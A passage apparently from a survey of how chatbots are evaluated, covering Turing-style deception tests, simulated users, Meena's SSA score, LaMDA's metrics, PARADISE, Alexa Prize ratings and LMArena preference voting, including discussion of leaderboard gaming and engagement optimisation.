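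This is a strong argument for disclosure laws, because people evidently cannot protect themselves by paying attention. But these laws only work on companies that are willing to obey them, so they will not protect people from swindlers.

### When resemblance is the job

The whole purpose of some programs is to resemble a person. Companies that build assistants need to test them on thousands of conversations, and human testers are slow and expensive, so they have language models play the users. A model told simply to act as a user tends to be wordy and far too cooperative, so an assistant that does well with it may do badly with a curt, irritable customer.

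Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, score simulated users only on how human they seem, and ignore whether the assistant completes its task. They took 795 real conversations from four public collections and had a language model describe what each user wanted and how they behaved. A simulated user then received the description and talked to an assistant that followed the course of the original conversation. In one measure, a judge saw the real and simulated conversations without labels and chose the one in which the user sounded more human. A score of 0.5 means the judge could not tell them apart.

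The judge was a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It ranked Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most human-like of the simulated users and often preferred them to the real people. The ranking is somewhat suspect because a judge may favor models from its own developer. When Hathidara and colleagues had other models judge a simulated user based on GPT-4o, the two judges from OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, clearly preferred it to the real people, while Claude and Gemini did not. However, the scores Claude 4 Sonnet gave correlated with those of human raters at about 0.5 to 0.7.

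A further experiment varied how much information the simulated users had about the people they were playing. On ClariQ, a collection of information searches, they never beat a real user when given no description. Claude scored 0.62 with the full description and 0.84 with only a topic of three to eight words, so it seemed more human with the topic alone. But its score on a separate measure of how closely it behaved like that particular person fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. This drift from what the real user wanted is a defect for software testing, but it would have counted as an improvement under a test of indistinguishability alone.

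Training by role-play has similar needs. A medical student who practises on a simulated patient learns little if the patient lists every symptom in order, as a helpful assistant would. The patient should ramble, forget the name of a drug and perhaps lie about drinking. Likewise, a blacksmith in a medieval video game should not know the melting point of tungsten. These roles require the ignorance and evasion that spoil an ordinary socialbot.

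Hardly any of these uses involve deceiving anyone. The student knows that the patient is a program, the player knows that the blacksmith is one, and the assistant under test is itself software. The programs must be humanlike, sometimes very humanlike, but nobody has to mistake them for people. A bot that keeps a telephone fraudster talking works only if the fraudster believes it is a person, but such products are rare.

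### A goal or a warning

A designer who adopts the Turing test as a goal wants the win rate to rise. A regulator or safety researcher can use the same test to find out how easily a machine could deceive people, and would prefer a low win rate. These two purposes need different experiments.

Persona prompts are the clearest example. If researchers want to credit a model with an ability, it seems a little unfair for them to write its character. If they want to learn what a fraudster could do with the model, they should give it every possible help, because a fraudster will. Publishing such prompts also carries little risk, now that ChatGPT can write a successful one on request.

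The pass mark also changes when the test is used as a warning. A machine that wins 40% of its games fails Turing's test if the standard is 50%, but as a warning that rate is already serious. Two in five people chose the machine over a real person even though they were trying to identify it, and someone who sends a million messages can deceive many people with a far lower success rate. LLaMa's uncertain result among the undergraduates is enough to justify concern, though it is a poor basis for announcing a pass.

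A test meant to warn of deception should also include the people a deceiver would target. Expert interrogators would show whether detection is possible at all, which is useful to people who investigate fraud. To estimate the danger to the public, researchers need to test ordinary people, including older people and those who rarely use AI. Each participant should talk to a single witness, because people on a dating site, for example, are not guaranteed a human for comparison. Ideally, participants would not know that machines were involved. That is hard to arrange ethically, so laboratory figures probably understate how often people would be deceived in ordinary life.

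Results of this kind could be directly useful under Article 50. A provider who wants to leave out the notice must argue that an average member of the intended audience would find it obvious that the system is a machine. A two-party test with members of that audience would check this claim, and a provider whose chatbot passed for human in even a fifth of the conversations would struggle to defend it.

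## Scoring human-likeness without deceiving the judge

Human-likeness can be scored without disguising the machine as a person. Raters know or suspect that they are dealing with a machine, and they grade how human its replies are. This approach falls between the Turing test and asking users whether they enjoyed a conversation. Most of the best-known methods date from 2019 to 2022 and were built for chatbots that today's language models have long since surpassed.

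A chatbot that doesn't pretend to be human can still score well by giving safe, vague replies, so Google's method included a second question to prevent this.

### Meena and its score

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented Meena, a neural network that Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. They told crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) that they would be talking to an experimental chatbot. The workers chatted about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labelled each of Meena's replies.

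Workers first labelled whether the reply made sense in context. A reply failed if anything seemed off, such as if it was confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it passed, the worker also decided whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it is not specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer would count as specific. Replies that made no sense automatically counted as not specific. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the mean of the percentage of replies labelled sensible and the percentage labelled specific.

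Here are ten invented replies, labelled by these rules:

| Message | Reply | Sensible | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| I've taken up beekeeping. | How many hives do you have? | yes | yes |
| My sister is getting married. | That's nice. | yes | no |
| Is gold heavier than lead? | I don't know. | yes | no |
| I burnt the rice again. | Try a lower heat with the lid on. | yes | yes |
| Do you like the sea? | Seventeen, usually. | no | no |
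| I can't sleep. | Is it the heat, or are you worried? | yes | yes |
| We're moving to Leeds. | Lovely, you'll be right on the coast. | no | no |
| My bus was late. | OK. | yes | no |
| I'm learning the cello. | How are your fingertips? | yes | yes |
| Who wrote *Emma*? | Jane Austen. | yes | yes |

Eight replies are sensible and five are specific, so the SSA is (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%. "I don't know" is sensible because plenty of people couldn't compare gold and lead, but it scores half as much as a good reply because it would answer almost any question. The remark about Leeds is clearly about Leeds, but it scores nothing because the city is inland.

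If the bot had said "I don't know" instead of its two nonsensical replies, its score would have risen to 75%. If it had given that answer all ten times, it would have scored 50% at most. A specific reply therefore scores higher on average than an evasive one whenever the specific reply is more likely than not to make sense.

Adiwardana and colleagues tested the evasive strategy with GenericBot, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They used 1,477 short conversations, partly drawn from Loebner Prize transcripts. Raters found 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

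In free conversation, people scored 86%, with 97% of their replies sensible and 75% specific. Meena scored 72%, or 79% after changes to how it selected replies. Mitsuku, the Loebner winner, scored 56%, though this was the website version, not the one that had competed.

### Perplexity

Because human ratings are slow to collect, Adiwardana and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that people have written. For a text of n tokens, it is

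```
perplexity = (p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(-1/n)
```

where p1 is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p2 the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Suppose a reply has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Meena's best version had a perplexity of 10.2, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens.

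Across versions of Meena, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). This surprised the team, because earlier automatic scores based on shared words had correlated poorly with human ratings. The result suggested that a chatbot could come closer to human conversation just by getting better at predicting what people say next.

However, the figure only compares versions of one system. The rise from 72% to 79% also came from a different way of sampling words and a rule against repetition, with no change to the network or its perplexity. Perplexity is probably a worse guide to current assistants, because preference alignment deliberately moves them away from predicting ordinary human text.

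### What LaMDA added

LaMDA was Google's next conversational model. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explain that as models improved, asking whether a reply was sensible and specific was no longer enough. If someone asks how to throw a ball, "pick it up and then throw it" meets both criteria but is useless. The researchers added a third label, interestingness, for replies that would catch someone's attention or were witty, unexpected or insightful.

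They also scored safety and groundedness, the share of factual replies that a known source supports. An early draft of one reply shows why groundedness was needed. It said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, but he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. A rater who didn't look this up could easily have marked the reply sensible, specific and interesting.

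LaMDA's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time, and raters found them more interesting than crowd workers' replies. Thoppilan and colleagues call the workers' replies a weak baseline because the workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. Only 73.2% of LaMDA's factual replies had a source to support them.

For chatbots with a particular role, the team also measured helpfulness and whether the replies suited the role. In one test, the model played Mount Everest and answered questions about itself. Before the extra training, its replies suited the role 85% of the time but were helpful only 18% of the time. The extra training raised these figures to 91% and 65%.

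### A bot can be enjoyable without seeming human

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested 28 versions of a small chatbot, each with more than 100 crowd workers. The worker and the chatbot each received a short invented character, with traits such as being left-handed, and had to get to know each other. Afterwards, the workers rated how much they enjoyed talking to their partner, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"), and whether the partner was a bot or a human, from 1 ("definitely a bot") to 4 ("definitely a human"). As in the Turing test, the second question implied that the partner might be human.

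| Partner | Enjoyment | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.04 | 3.35 |
| Most enjoyable version of the bot | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Same bot without repetition or question control | 2.29 | 1.71 |

The best version of the chatbot was almost as enjoyable to talk to as a person, but it scored a full point lower on humanness. It asked a question in about 66% of its messages, compared with 29% in the human conversations used for training. People apparently enjoyed being asked about themselves, even when the chatbot asked more often than most people would.

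The result has limits. Talking to a stranger in an assigned character is only mildly enjoyable, so people did not set a high standard for the bot to match. Also, when See and colleagues fixed the bot's worst fault, repeating itself, that change alone raised both enjoyment (from 2.29 to 2.82) and humanness (from 1.71 to 2.40).

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) reports an experiment in which people talked to various models and then answered LaMDA's three quality questions. They rated TextDavinci the most human, sensible and interesting, but were about as willing to keep talking to Davinci, whose replies they rated the most specific.

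### Comparing transcripts

Scores out of four depend on how strict each rater is. To avoid this, Li, Weston and Roller showed raters two complete transcripts side by side in *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) and asked them to choose between the two highlighted speakers. They tried 13 questions and kept those on which raters agreed most. Agreement was 87.5% for "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", 76.9% for "Which speaker sounds more human?" and 71.4% when raters had to guess which speaker was the bot. Each question had only about 20 ratings, so the difference between the last two is roughly one rating. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on the chatbot Blender, used this method as its main evaluation.

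Readers comparing transcripts chose the person over the best chatbot as sounding more human only 54% of the time. They chose the person over one of See and colleagues' bots 59% of the time, although people who had talked to that bot rated it 0.91 points less human than a person. If those ratings roughly follow bell curves, a gap that size corresponds to readers choosing the person about 77% of the time. The questions were worded differently, but readers seem to have been worse at noticing the difference than people who took part in the conversations, as with PARRY.

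To save time, Li and colleagues also had each chatbot talk to itself and showed raters the conversations. The ranking stayed the same except for one bot, which did reasonably well with people but came last when talking to itself because the conversation quickly degenerated.

In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had different bots talk to each other and mixed the transcripts with conversations between people. Raters saw only the beginning of a conversation, typically two, three or five exchanges, and labelled each speaker as human, bot or unsure. The researchers ranked the bots by how long they went undetected, using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare treatments. If a rater identifies a bot after five exchanges, the bot became detectable at some point in those five; otherwise, it lasted at least that long. A rating took around 25 seconds,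 whereas a conversation with a bot took two to four minutes.

This method deceives no one in the conversation, but it still rewards bots for passing as human. Making sense generally helped bots survive undetected, but being specific mostly made no difference. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the bots may not have been noticeably vague. Vagueness may also do little harm when raters are only looking for a machine, which is why Google scored specificity separately.

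The method also assumes that raters will eventually spot every bot. Language models that win 15-minute Turing tests have made this doubtful, and the method cannot rank bots that nobody detects.

### What became of these measures

By 2024, the basic questions no longer separated systems well. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), three fairly modest systems all scored about 0.85 out of 1 for sensibleness. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) described fluency and relevance as outdated criteria and recommended focusing on coherence and common sense. *Soda-Eval* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) likewise found that conversations written by GPT-3.5 were fluent and relevant but had recurring faults in coherence and common sense, though its roughly 120,000 labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

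Since then, language models have taken over much of the rating. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) uses one to score context maintenance, interestingness, knowledge use and naturalness, a list close to LaMDA's. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) still includes specificity as one of several dimensions. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) notes that many recent papers still report the old word-overlap scores, and it cites a survey which concluded that model judges need careful checking against human ones.

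Researchers now measure human-likeness mainly in simulated users and characters, like those that Hathidara and colleagues test. The toolkit *SDialog* (2025) counts hesitations, filler words and the small noises listeners make. In *DialogueForge* (2025), a language model judges whether the supposedly human side of a conversation was written by AI. In one example, it suspected that a speaker was AI because the messages were unusually detailed, structured and coherent, although coherence had been a sign of human-likeness five years earlier.

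### Competence and incidental traits

Human-likeness combines two kinds of trait. Some are conversational skills that any partner needs, human or not, such as making sense, remembering what the other person said and staying on the point. Others are incidental human traits, such as typos, ignorance and having a body, which a user who knows that the partner is a machine would hardly miss.

A recent scoring method shows how much the incidental traits can matter. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) had GPT-5 list what distinguished the human witnesses from the machines in 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. They reduced the list to 16 traits, had GPT-5 rate each witness on them from 1 to 5, and fitted a weight to each trait. The weighted sum identified witnesses correctly 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the original interrogators in the same games.

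Brief and casual replies had the largest weight, 1.37. With everything else equal, one more point on that trait multiplies the odds that the witness is human by e^1.37, or about 3.9. One more point for typos and uneven punctuation doubles the odds. One more point for natural follow-up questions lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.65, and one more point for staying on topic lowers them too, multiplying them by 0.83.

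Hasan and colleagues warn that the negative weights are hard to interpret. The traits overlap, so a weight doesn't show what a trait would do on its own. Building on the other person's message did count in a witness's favour. Even so, training a model to raise this score made it seem more human. In 326 comparisons, people played doctors and talked to two simulated patients. The trained model won 62% of its comparisons, the untrained version 54% and GPT-4o-mini 34%. When asked how they decided, 22 of 55 people mentioned brevity and 17 mentioned excessive politeness or formality. This is a sensible way to train a simulated patient, but it would be odd to reward a companion for typos and penalise it for follow-up questions.

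Some traits belong to both kinds. Brevity is often courteous, and "I don't know" is a good reply when it is true. That reply becomes incidental only when the program can give the answer but imitates someone who doesn't know it.

Claims to have a body are a clearer case, and the older scores did not penalize them. Meena said it had been to Fiji once and had never seen a more beautiful place, and the raters marked the reply both sensible and specific. Thoppilan and colleagues exempted remarks like "I baked three cakes last week" from fact-checking because the model might be playing a character. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) calls such remarks "falsely anthropomorphic utterances". They may do no harm in a game, but a partner that invents experiences is hard to trust, and people interviewed for *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) named trust among the things they valued in a conversation, along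 with common ground, attentive listening and humour.

### Above the human score

Adiwardana and colleagues treated the human SSA score of 86% as a target for chatbots. A chatbot whose replies were all sensible and specific would score 100%. If SSA measures resemblance to people, this chatbot would be less human-like than Meena, because its score would be 14 points from the human score, while Meena's was 7 points away. Above 86%, therefore, SSA makes sense only as a measure of quality, not of human-likeness.

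Whether a chatbot scores "above human level" also depends on which humans it is compared with. Meena was compared with volunteers at Google chatting with one another, and LaMDA with crowd workers who had little reason to make an effort.

Comparing socialbots with humans is still useful for abilities that short chats don't test. Meena's conversations lasted at most 28 turns, which the team admitted might be too short for deeper topics or longer-term memory. A friend may remember a month later that somebody's mother was ill, and a developer could reasonably ask whether a socialbot would remember too.

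Specificity is the harder case because more of it is not always better. People scored 75% on specificity, which Adiwardana and colleagues attribute to passing lapses of ideas, interest or knowledge, but some of the 25% of replies that weren't specific were probably good listening. Someone halfway through a story about a night in hospital may only want to hear "oh no" or "go on". Either reply would count as not specific because it would fit many other stories, and only the person telling the story can say whether it was the right one.

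## Measuring what users make of a conversation

The simplest way to find out what someone made of a conversation is to ask them when it ends. Researchers who built booking systems did this in the 1990s and wanted to connect the answers with things a computer can measure, such as the number of errors and the length of the conversation. Amazon later tried the same with socialbots, on a much larger scale.

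### PARADISE

Suppose two telephone services give out train times. One asks callers to confirm every detail and usually gets the details right, but its calls last about twice as long. The other is quicker and makes more mistakes. Which is better depends on how much callers mind delays and mistakes. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed working this out from the callers' own satisfaction ratings. Their formula is

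```
performance = α × N(κ) − (w1 × N(c1) + w2 × N(c2) + ...)
```

Here κ (kappa) is success at the task, and each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances in the call. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts utterances and seconds on the same scale. Linear regression sets the weights, α and the w's, to the values that best predict the callers' satisfaction.

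Kappa is the share of details that the caller and the system exchanged correctly, corrected for luck:

```
κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))
```

P(A) is the share of details a service gets right, and P(E) is the share it would get right by chance. In an example with invented figures, Walker and colleagues have the careful service get 79.5% of the details right, against 7.9% by chance, so its κ is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or 0.777. The quick service gets 59% right, for a κ of 0.555.

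A regression on 16 invented callers then gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs, the utterances spent on misunderstandings, a weight of 0.78. The careful service is 0.24 standard deviations above average on success, which adds 0.10 to its performance score, and 0.69 above average on repairs, which subtracts 0.54. Its score is therefore −0.44, while the quick service scores 0.44. The quick service, which is less accurate, seems to please callers more, but with so few callers the difference is not quite statistically significant.

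The formula doesn't work for a socialbot, because without a task there are no correct details from which to calculate κ. It also subtracts for extra utterances, which are a nuisance to someone booking a train but may be exactly what someone enjoying a chat wants. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that researchers now use *PARADISE* much less even for other systems, because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it. Its central idea, that users' ratings should determine which countable features matter, can still apply to a socialbot.

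### Five rounds of the Alexa Prize

A user who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the competing socialbots at random. The bot did not reveal which university had built it, so a university's reputation could not affect the rating. The user could stop at any time. Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and requested a rating from one to five stars. Some people gave answers like "three and a half", so Ram and colleagues changed the system to accept fractions.

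Asking users whether they want to talk to a socialbot again is reasonable, since wanting to is a good sign that the conversation was worth having. But it isn't quite the same as asking whether they enjoyed it. Someone can have a pleasant chat and feel no need for another, or want to try a hopeless bot again out of curiosity.

AWS (2016), Amazon's cloud-computing division, announced a $500,000 prize for the best team and another $1 million for the team's university if its bot could converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes. According to Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018), in *Alexa Prize*, the bot also needed an average rating of at least 4.

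Before the first finals, in November 2017, the average rating across all the bots rose from 2.76 to 3.16, and that of the three finalists from 2.77 to 3.35. Some teams had easily raised their ratings by adding games and quizzes, which also made conversations longer. Khatri and colleagues told the teams to remove these features because they did little for research on conversation. That was reasonable for a research contest, but some users did enjoy the quizzes, and a star rating doesn't show whether a user liked the conversation or the quiz.

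The winner was chosen at the finals, not by the public. Three people who talked for a living, such as talk-show hosts, conversed with the bots while five others listened and gave ratings. Sounding Board, from the University of Washington, won with an average score of 3.17 and conversations averaging 10 minutes 22 seconds. Among the public, half of all chats with the finalists lasted less than two minutes. The speakers at the finals had come to keep a conversation going, whereas users at home may have been busy with something else. *Athena 2.0* (2021), a paper on a later entry, notes that people also often opened the socialbot by accident, which produced many conversations of only one or two turns.

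*Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the second round of the Alexa Prize, the public's average rating reached 3.61 and the median conversation lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds. For the finals, Amazon had one person talk to the bot while three judges listened, and the clock stopped when a majority wanted the conversation to end. The winner, Gunrock, scored 3.1 and its conversations averaged 9 minutes 59 seconds, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California Davis* (2018).

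Emora won the third round in 2020 with a score of 3.81, ahead of runners-up on 3.17 and 3.14 (Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020)). The 2021 winner, Alquist, scored only 3.28, but its conversations averaged 14 minutes 14 seconds (Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*). Across all the bots in the 2021 finals, conversations averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds, more than double the 2020 figure (VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its socialbot challenge to boost conversational AI*). The winning score fell by half a star even though conversations became much longer, so longer conversations did not guarantee better scores. The judges changed between rounds, which may explain the fall.

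The public and the judges did not always agree about which bot was best. In 2021, the three bots with the highest public ratings went straight to the finals. Alquist was not among them and entered as one of Amazon's two wildcards, according to *Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge Year IV*. Alquist's team leader said that in earlier years the bot had done better with the public than in the finals.

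GauchoChat, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, won the fifth and last round in 2023. By then, to win the million-dollar grant, a team needed a score of at least 4.0 from the judges, who also had to find at least two-thirds of the final conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. Amazon Science reports that no team met this standard, and no team had met the goal in the first four rounds either.

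The public's ratings had been falling even as the technology improved:

| Finals | Best weekly average rating for any bot | Length that one chat in ten exceeded, for the best bot |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.71 | 14 min 19 s |
| 2021 | 3.56 | 12 min 7 s |
| 2023 | 3.50 | 9 min 8 s |

The 2020 figures come from *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*. In *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) attribute the lower ratings of 2023 to higher expectations. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier and given people a better idea of what a chatbot could do. The teams' new language models also took longer to answer, which matters more in speech than in text. A star was probably harder to earn in 2023 than in 2020, so ratings from different years are a poor measure of progress. It is much safer to compare ratings of bots that compete in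 the same weeks for the same pool of users. For the same reason, the failures up to 2023 don't show that today's voice assistants would fail the 20-minute test.

### Turns, errors and topics

Amazon also wanted measures that would show teams what to fix. Venkatesh and colleagues calculated several for the first-round bots and correlated each one with the users' ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the measure and the ratings rise together perfectly, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.

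| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Response error rate | Share of replies that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate | −0.88 |
| Duration | Median length of a conversation | 0.81 |
| Depth | Average number of turns in a row on one domain, such as sports | 0.73 |
| Domain coverage | How evenly conversations spread over domains | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Topic vocabulary | Number of different topic words, such as "Obama" or "NBA" | 0.07 (not significant) |

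During the 2017 semifinals, human annotators marked between 21% and 29% of replies as bad. The finalists had reduced this to about 11% by the finals.

Domain coverage relies on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If a bot has a share p of its conversations in each domain, its entropy in bits is

```
H = −Σ p × log2(p)
```

Suppose 70% of a bot's chats are about films and 10% each are about sports, politics and music. Films contribute 0.7 × 0.515, or 0.36 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.33. The total entropy is 1.36 bits, which is about as varied as an even split over two and a half domains. An even split over all four would give the maximum of 2 bits. Amazon's final measure also took account of how much the entropy varied, so bots that were consistently broad scored higher.

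Users gave little credit for breadth, probably because they could not see it. A bot can score the full 2 bits even if every user talks about only one subject, as long as different users choose different ones. A user who discusses only film cannot tell that the bot handles politics badly. Venkatesh and colleagues still had a reason to measure breadth, since a bot with a few polished scripts might please users without being able to discuss much else.

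They then combined the measures into one score. A bot earned a point on each measure if it was statistically tied with the two bots that users rated highest. The total correlated with the ratings at 0.66, more weakly than error rate or duration did alone. Equal weighting may have caused this, because it lets topic vocabulary count as much as errors. PARADISE avoids the problem by fitting the weights to the ratings. An equal-weight score makes sense only if one thinks the ratings miss something, in which case agreement with the ratings is weak support for it.

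### Is a longer conversation a better one?

The correlation of 0.81 between duration and ratings compares whole bots, and duration is a much weaker guide to how users rate single conversations. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) studied over 10,000 conversations with SlugBot, a semifinalist in 2018. For this one bot, the correlation between a conversation's length and its rating was only 0.18, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

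Bots with longer conversations did not always have higher ratings. SlugBot's conversations averaged about 27 turns and had a median duration of 144 seconds. Gunrock, that year's winner, averaged 22 turns and had a median of two minutes or less in the last week of August, but its rating was 3.56, compared with SlugBot's 3.09 for the month.

One reason is that misunderstandings use up turns. In one of the train dialogues in *PARADISE*, the system mishears Torino as Trento, and it takes 23 utterances to find a train that another system finds in 10. A simple count of turns would rate the first caller as more than twice as engaged. Venkatesh and colleagues knew of this problem and concluded from a random sample of socialbot conversations that the effect was negligible. They give no figure, and annotators were marking around a quarter of the replies as bad at the time, so it is hard to be sure.

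The number of turns also depends on the activity. SlugBot could tell stories, play verbal games, make small talk and look things up. Conversations that included a story had the highest average rating, 3.62, but the stories took up only 8.5 turns on average because a listener says little during a story. Games took 15.3 turns and had a rating of 3.20, and small talk was similar. Looking things up had the fewest turns, 5.3, and the lowest rating, 3.01. The ratings don't prove that stories caused the enjoyment, because users partly chose the activities and anyone who stayed long enough to hear a story may already have been enjoying the chat.

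*Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) is more favourable to length as a measure of quality. It applies the regression from *PARADISE* to Athena, another Alexa Prize bot, to predict ratings and length. The best model explained only 13.5% of the variation in ratings, but 86% of the variation in length. The paper suggests that length may be a more reliable indicator of quality for this reason. This doesn't really follow, because something can be easy to predict without being a good measure of quality. For example, the length of a bad telephone call could be predicted very well from the number of misunderstandings in it. The paper also makes the better argument that Alexa users were free to stop whenever they liked, so those who stayed presumably had some reason to.

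Microsoft went furthest in using conversation length as a target. It launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe how they optimised it for conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before the user stops. They report an average of 23, which they say is higher than for other chatbots or conversations between people. They also say XiaoIce had talked to over 660 million users.

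XiaoIce's 23 turns look less exceptional beside Gunrock's 22, though people mostly typed to XiaoIce and spoke to Gunrock, and the two teams may not have counted turns in the same way. If XiaoIce learns to book tickets, a user who wants one can get it quickly and leave, which lowers the number of turns. Zhou and colleagues accept this because they expect a useful XiaoIce to bring people back, so they aim to raise the long-run average rather than the length of the next session. This avoids the crudest mistake, which would be to make the bot slow at booking tickets, but it still treats more conversation as the goal, whether or not that is good for the user.

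### How many ratings are enough?

Ratings of socialbots vary widely. In the first Alexa Prize, their standard deviation was 1.5 stars on a scale from one to five. SlugBot's ratings had almost the same spread, with many ones and fives, so relatively few users rated their conversation near its average of 3.09.

This makes small differences between bots hard to detect. If each bot has n ratings, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 1.5 × √(2/n). For a difference of 0.1 star to be significant at the usual 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

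```
n = 2 × (1.96 × 1.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,700
```

With 1,700 ratings for each bot, an experimenter will miss a true difference of 0.1 star about half the time, because chance will make the measured difference smaller than 0.1. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the experimenter needs about 3,500 ratings per bot. Only about one Alexa user in five left a rating, so collecting that many would take some 17,500 conversations per bot. Amazon could manage this, but a laboratory that collects 100 ratings per bot can only detect differences of about 0.4 star or more, which is as large as the whole improvement across the bots in 2017.

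Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the users who give them differ from those who don't. The four users in five who left no rating may have been more bored than the rest, or busier. Amazon also asked users to help the university teams by giving feedback, which may have led some to rate more generously.

Recruiting raters solves the problem of missing ratings, but recruited raters can give lower scores than ordinary users. Venkatesh and colleagues recruited over 2,000 Alexa users to judge how engaging the bots were. These raters scored more than 10,000 conversations and gave an average of 2.4 stars, while ordinary users gave 3.0. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people become stricter when told what to look for. People who had talked to the same bot at least twice were also a little stricter than average, at 2.8. The recruited raters still put the bots in almost the same order as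 ordinary users did, with a correlation of 0.93. So recruited raters can probably show which of two bots people prefer, but an absolute target such as "4 out of 5" means little unless one knows who will give the ratings.

Paid testers may also behave differently during the conversation, like the restaurant-guide tester who accepts "any kind of food" because their job is to finish the task. The Alexa Prize's public ratings avoided this problem because the users were unpaid.

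Real users disagree too. Bowden and colleagues asked 16 people to use SlugBot for 20 to 30 minutes and explain their reactions. Some had expected little and were impressed, while others, particularly those with little experience of Alexa, had expected a free-flowing conversation and were disappointed. SlugBot had made this worse by announcing that it could talk about things the user was interested in. Nearly everyone felt that it controlled the small talk too much, yet some welcomed the same control in a riddle or a game because they knew what to say next. A low rating alone therefore doesn't show whether the bot was bad, the user hoped for too much or the user wanted to choose the subject.

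### Asking which one was better

Some of this variation disappears when the same person compares two bots. A generous user and a strict one can agree that bot A is better than bot B even if the first gives them 5 and 4 stars and the second gives them 2 and 1. In five small studies, Venkatesh and colleagues found that users often gave several bots the same number of stars but still had a clear order of preference.

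In the last Alexa Prize, Johnston and colleagues compared pairs of bots by taking only the users who had rated both and counting how many gave the first a higher rating. If the bots were equally good, about half should have. With 100 such users, 61 preferring the same bot would be significant, since a fair coin gives a result that lopsided less than 4% of the time. The method doesn't measure how much better the preferred bot was, and it covers only people who came back, so it probably leaves out those who most disliked the experience.

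Today's best-known comparison of chatbots relies entirely on preferences. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena. A visitor types a message, sees replies from two unnamed language models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It then gives every model a score, so that a model with a lead of D points should win a share of

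```
1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))
```

of the votes between the two. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of them.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) resembles the Alexa Prize in its anonymity and random pairing, but its conversations are much shorter, averaging 1.3 turns. A vote cast after one reply is reasonable evidence about the quality of an answer, but weak evidence about whether anyone would want to talk to the model for 20 minutes. Many visitors also come to test models rather than to meet a need of their own.

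Style also affects the votes. In August 2024, the site's researchers added reply length and formatting to their statistical model. Longer replies won more votes, and length mattered far more than headings, bold type or lists. Once they adjusted for these features, some smaller models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

This adjustment may not be right for a socialbot. For someone who wants facts, a long, attractive answer is no better than a short one with the same content, so a vote for its looks is an error. In a social conversation, manner is a large part of what people enjoy, and removing its effect would remove some of what the vote should measure. The vote's main weakness is that the voter sees the style only briefly, and jokes and emojis that win a vote after one reply may be tiresome by the tenth.

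Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which took second place with chatty replies full of emojis. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even without tuning. If 27 equally good variants each have a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be roughly 20 points too high on average.

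### More than one verdict

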